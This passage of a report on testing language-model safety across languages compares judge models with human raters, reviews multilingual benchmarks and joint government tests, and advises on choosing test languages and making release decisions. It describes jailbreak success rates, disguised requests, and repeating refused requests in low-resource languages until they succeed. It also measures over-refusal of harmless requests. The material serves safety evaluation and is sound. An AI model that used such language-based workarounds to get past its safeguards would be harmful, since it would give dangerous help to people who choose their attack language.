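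Collections of harmful requests have the opposite problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is for advice on how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing this request is unhelpful, but the attack success rate doesn't measure that.

### How far to trust the judge

The simplest check on a judge is how often a second judge gives the same verdict, but this can be misleading when most answers are clear refusals. Suppose two judges rate 100 answers. Both call 90 safe and 2 harmful, and they disagree about the other 8. They agree on 92% of all the answers, but on only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them called harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is 0.29.

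Neuwinger and colleagues compared their main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with two others by calculating kappa on about 5,000 answers from versions of Apertus and Llama. Half of the answers were to harmful requests.

| Languages | Harmful answers, Llama Guard 4 | Harmful answers, Llama-3.3-70B | Refusals of harmless requests, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| High-resource | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
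| Medium-resource | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Low-resource | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The judges agreed well about refusals in every group, so measured over-refusal depends more on disputed labels than on the choice of judge. They agreed much less about harm, especially outside English. Of the 1,134 answers in the sample that GPT-OSS-Safeguard labeled harmful, Llama Guard 4 labeled only 542 harmful. The team found that the main reason was GPT-OSS-Safeguard's stricter standard, which also counts answers as harmful if they comply only partly or have both harmful and harmless uses.

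The fall from 0.53 to 0.31 may therefore occur because the judges understand low-resource languages poorly, or because the models give more partial or muddled answers in those languages, and strict and lenient judges differ on such answers. Either way, the choice of judge affects the reported failure rate more in a low-resource language than in English.

Miao and colleagues found a similar decline. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 97% of answers in English, 74% in Korean and 65% in Swahili. Agreement was lower in Korean than in English even though Korean has plenty of digital text, so a developer shouldn't assume that a judge is reliable in every language with plenty of text.

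Judge models can rate individual answers differently and still show that training made a model safer. Under both alternative judges, training on MSafeTemp also reduced harmful answers from Apertus and Llama. The judges' results were less consistent on whether the released Apertus was less safe in translation than in English. On HarmBench, it was less safe in translation by 4.1 percentage points according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 3.5 according to Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama Guard 4's ratings gave a small, very uncertain gap in the other direction. Comparing a model before and after training in the same language is therefore more reliable than comparing two languages.

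Human raters are a better check if they understand the language well, and governments have used them in joint tests. Zhang and colleagues reported perfect agreement between GPT-5.2 and two human raters in Swahili, but this covered only 30 answers. The raters also relied on Google Translate, so they could have missed anything the translation lost.

### One attempt or many

A report should also give the number of requests and how many times the model answered each one. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 315 requests in a language, its measured rate is 3.2%, but the true rate for similar requests could be from about 2% to 6%. With samples of this size, a difference of one or two percentage points is too small to rank two languages.

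Repeated attempts matter most for deliberate attacks. Neuwinger and colleagues disguised each of 200 harmful requests in ten ways. Against Llama-3.1-8B, attempts succeeded 19.2% of the time on average, but at least one of the ten disguises worked for 60.0% of the requests.

Testing only one answer per request may be especially misleading in low-resource languages. When Zhang and colleagues sent each request ten times, models gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. An attacker using one of those languages may therefore succeed by repeating a request that the model refused the first time.

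## Native speakers and local harms in tests before release

People who speak a language well can notice errors that a judge model misses or a translation hides. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies since renamed, examined how much difference this makes by jointly testing two open models in ten languages in the run-up to February 2025. Singapore led the work, and other participants included Japan, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

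### Two models in ten languages

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The teams started with about 700 English requests on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. A judge model rated the answers, then speakers of each language rated them too, and the human rating counted where the two ratings differed.

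The models tested were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The lessons about how to test will probably stay useful for longer.

The main score was the share of acceptable answers, meaning relevant ones that didn't help with anything harmful. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but none was more than about 10% to 15% lower.

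The gap depended on the kind of harm. In most languages, the models were safest on intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages. The share of acceptable answers was lower in English than in the best-scoring language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

The models were especially easy to jailbreak in Japanese and Korean, although both languages have plenty of digital text. In the Japanese team's tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 127 attacks for which the models' answers differed between Korean and English; 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. A developer who tested only English and a few low-resource languages would have missed this weakness.

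Averages over the harm categories can hide such gaps. The average difference between French and English was only about 1 point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy requests and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

A test in one language may also end up measuring a model's answers in another. One of the models answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects its answers in those two languages.

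### What the judge model missed

In an early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) noted that the automated ratings looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers then found errors in the ratings, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In the full results, the automated judge and the human raters disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

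The usual reason was that an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted such answers. The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model, covering every category except jailbreaking.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
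| Acceptable according to people but not the judge | 0 | 0 |

The judge's verdict of acceptable or unacceptable matched the raters' for 90% of the first model's answers and 95% of the second's. But the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. Its verdicts would have given the first model a failure rate of about 10%, compared with 20% based on the human ratings.

The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese raters could see the judge's verdicts and may have been inclined to agree with them. Vij and colleagues recommend hiding these verdicts in future.

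The judge also missed many refusals, recognising only 67 of the 152 that the Japanese raters found in the first model's answers. According to the Canadian team, the judge usually overlooked a refusal in Farsi unless it came at the start of the answer. Refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean are often indirect, since a blunt one can seem rude. An automated measure of over-refusal could therefore be too low in these languages. Newer judges agree much better with one another about refusals, but they could all be missing the indirect ones.

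Human ratings have their own problems. Many languages had only one or two raters, and each model answered each request only once. The four reviewers of the Korean answers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for borderline answers, separate labels for nonsense and mixed-language answers, several raters who check one another's work, and repeated runs. They also suggest trying different judge models and instructions, and automatically sending borderline answers to people.

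### Models that carry out tasks

The network later ran a similar exercise with agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages.

Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% by language for one model and from 14% to 35% for the other. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the first model. The team found no consistent pattern across languages. One judge model disagreed with human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

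These pass rates reflect both safety and ability. An agent could fail some harmless tasks because it couldn't use its tools properly, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. Translation also caused some failures. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool could fail even if the model had behaved well. The results are therefore weak evidence about which languages are less safe for agents, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a chat model's language gaps will stay the same once it uses tools.

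### Local names in the same request

Even a perfectly translated English request is about a harm that an English speaker thought of. To test whether local content makes a difference, Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated requests with localized ones built from the same templates. The table gives attack success rates for the models with the most failures.

| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localized |
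|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.3% |

Not every template can include a local name, so the averages cover different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues compared matching pairs and found that localizing lowered attack success for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. Local names may have made the harm easier to recognise.

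Localized requests can still find failures that translated ones miss. When the team kept the wording the same and changed only the names and other harmful terms, the two versions succeeded about equally often, but frequently on different requests. By the team's figures, of every 100 requests that succeeded in at least one version, about 40 to 45 succeeded in both and about 25 succeeded only with the local terms. A developer who tested only the translated version would miss those 25.

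This is weaker evidence for local content than it seems. If two versions succeed equally often, each must account for about half of the failures that appear in only one of them, whatever the reason for the difference. Two generic versions of a request can also give different results. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing one set of terms per template missed roughly half of the templates that failed with some set. A fair test would compare the local version with a second generic one. If the second generic version also found a quarter of the failures, the benefit would come from trying more versions and not from local knowledge.

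### Harms that local people choose

Local content matters more when local people decide what to test. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built *UbuntuGuard*, a test of guard models in ten African languages, using questions by doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts. A Google project had collected these questions from 155 people in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

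GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The model under test had to decide whether each conversation followed the rules.

The table gives F1 scores for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
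|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

NVIDIA chose nine training languages for CultureGuard after tests that included no African languages. The model's drop of almost 20 points here suggests that those nine were not enough for African languages.

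The scores for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B also matter for MSafeTemp, because Neuwinger and colleagues used this model as their main judge. Their task was different, but a judge that makes many more errors in African languages could have distorted their results for Zulu or Hausa. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the judge its rules in English, which worked better for 11 of the 15 models.

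The experts chose the topics, but they didn't write the African-language text. Its quality is uneven, especially in the rules. An automatic check gave the translated Igbo conversations an average of 92% and the Igbo rules only 43%. The team discarded pairs below 70%, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 to 98 pairs. Only four native speakers checked translations, 20 pairs each. Some of the drop from English may therefore come from poor translations that passed the filter.

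*SEA-SafeguardBench* has more text by native speakers. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built it for English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It contains 21,640 requests and answers in three parts. The first consists of general requests that were translated by machine and then corrected by native speakers. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe requests about 1,338 local topics. The third consists of requests for content that encourages behavior that is unacceptable in a particular country.

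Every item also has an English version, so researchers can separate the effect of language from that of local content. The next table gives scores for recognising harmful requests. A score of 100 means the model ranks every harmful request above every harmless one.

| Model | General, English | General, local languages | Unacceptable acts, English | Unacceptable acts, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
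| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

Across all 20 models, scores were 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English in each part. Scores dropped much more from general requests to locally unacceptable acts, by about 30 points for GPT-4o, even when everything was in English. Translating ordinary English safety data into Thai would probably do little to reduce that drop.

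Part of this fall comes from the scoring. The measure gives lower scores when a test contains fewer harmful requests, and the third part has many requests that Tasawong and colleagues labelled "sensitive" and scored as safe. They used that label when their four raters had no clear majority. For example, some raters thought criticism of the Thai royal family was safe, and others did not. GPT-4o also scored 98.1 in the local languages on the requests that native speakers wrote about local topics, so not all local content gives models trouble.

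Some local harms begin with an innocent question. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave harmful answers to almost none of the translated requests in MSafeTemp. A test of refusals can't find this problem, because the model should answer such questions correctly, not refuse them.

### Which languages to test

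A developer can start by running an automated test in every language it can get usable translations for. Native speakers are scarcer, so it has to choose which languages to test with them. Here is one way to divide 16 languages.

| Group | Languages | What the group tests | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 5 | Harm to the largest number of people | A judgement about whom to protect first |
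| In the safety data, but with little text | 3 | Whether the safety data worked | Olmo's poor results in Amharic |
| Left out of the safety data, but usable | 6 | Whether safety transferred | Apertus's results in Zulu and Hausa |
| Barely usable | 2 | Whether failures are hidden by nonsense | Qwen's unusable answers in Swahili |

The experiments support including each of the last three groups, but how many languages to include from each is a matter of judgement. A developer that keeps its weights private and worries mostly about attackers might include two fewer languages from the first group and two more from the third.

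The third group is the largest because it stands in for all the languages that nobody will test. A random choice is risky when only a few languages are weak. In the MSafeTemp experiment, Zulu and Hausa were the two clear failures for Apertus among 16 held-out languages. A developer who picked four of the 16 at random would have had a 55% chance of missing both:

(12/16) × (11/15) = 0.55

With eight languages, the chance would still have been 23%. It is better to pick languages in which the model seems most likely to fail. These are probably languages it writes well enough to be useful but clearly less well than major languages, and those with bad results in the automated test. Native speakers should also check one or two languages that did well in that test, because the judge may have missed failures there.

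Language family and script are useful for choosing between otherwise similar candidate languages. The evidence for giving them more weight is mixed. Failures clustered by family in the test of ten models in 79 languages, but results for Zulu were poor in MSafeTemp even though the safety data included Swahili, a related language.

If a model fails a safety test in a held-out language, the developer may add that language to the safety data. Developers can then no longer use it to test whether safety transfers to languages outside that data, so the next test needs a new held-out language.

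### What native speakers should check

Before the test, native speakers should read the requests and remove any that have lost their meaning. They should also check whether each request is harmful where they live. For example, the Canadian team had a request about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

Native speakers should then add their own requests, written the way people really write, including slang and mixed languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) recommend involving people who know the setting where the model will be used, and mention a test for which Indian community health workers explained how people look for health information. Some of the new requests should be innocent questions to which a wrong answer would be dangerous, such as whether a local product is safe to eat.

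In the Japanese data, people agreed with the judge on every answer it marked as harmful, so checking only those answers after the test would have found none of its mistakes. All 59 harmful answers that it missed were among the 531 it marked as acceptable and didn't count as refusals, and none were among the 217 it counted as refusals. With a judge like this one, the best use of a rater's time is therefore to read a random sample of the acceptable answers that weren't counted as refusals. A stricter judge might instead mark acceptable answers as harmful, so raters should first check a small sample of each kind of verdict.

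At least two people should rate each answer independently. Three would be better for politics, religion and other subjects on which speakers disagree. If the raters disagree, the developer should report that instead of forcing a single rating.

### When to train more, restrict or delay

The developer should decide before the test how to respond to each possible result, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result when the release date is close. The responses below are judgements, since no experiment can show how much harm is acceptable.

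| Result in a language | Response |
|---|---|
| Useful help with weapons capable of mass harm, confirmed by an expert | Delay the release and fix the problem |
| Clearly more harmful answers than in English, on other subjects | Train on more safety data, then test again |
| Many refusals of harmless requests | Add harmless examples, then test again |
| Mostly unusable answers | Don't list the language as supported, and restrict its use where possible |
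| Raters disagree, or there are too few usable answers | Treat the language as untested |

One confirmed answer is enough in the first row because an attacker can choose the language and needs only one success. For the second row, the developer needs enough requests to distinguish a real gap from chance. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 300 requests in English and 15 of 300 in Hausa, the true rates are probably 0.3% to 3% in English and 3% to 8% in Hausa, which is good evidence of a gap. If it gave only 6 harmful answers in Hausa, the developer should test more requests before deciding.

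More refusal examples are unlikely to help in the fourth row, since the model first has to learn the language better. A developer that runs the service itself can block or limit the language in the meantime. Developers can't do this once people have downloaded an open model, so a failure serious enough to restrict a language in a hosted model should delay the release of an open one.

If a failure in one language delays a model's release everywhere, millions of people wait because of a problem that may affect a few thousand. This is a good reason to reserve delay for severe harms and for failures that a restriction can't contain.

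### What governments and companies have agreed

In February 2026, the Indian government announced a voluntary pledge on tests in several languages as part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are among the companies that signed, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the pledge as the first of its kind and a clear but nonbinding requirement to evaluate models in multiple languages. The wording reported in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) is softer. Companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages, and can choose their own methods. The reported text doesn't specify a number of languages or a result that would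 hold back a release. It covers how well AI works in general, so a company could arguably meet the pledge by helping to build a test of school knowledge in Hindi.

A newer agreement deals more directly with safety but seems to leave out languages. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), it includes internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, with no mention of tests in particular languages. An auditor could still ask for results in each language. The same article quotes the head of the Indian trade body Nasscom, who contrasted the accord with the EU's binding rules. A legal duty to test in several languages would require binding rules of that kind.

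Also in September, 60 organisations, including leading AI developers, set a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language. They promised benchmarks to track progress and responsible practices on privacy and consent, according to WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). If they succeed, models will become fluent in many languages in which they now produce nonsense. Developers would learn little from safety tests in those languages today, but the tests will then be necessary.
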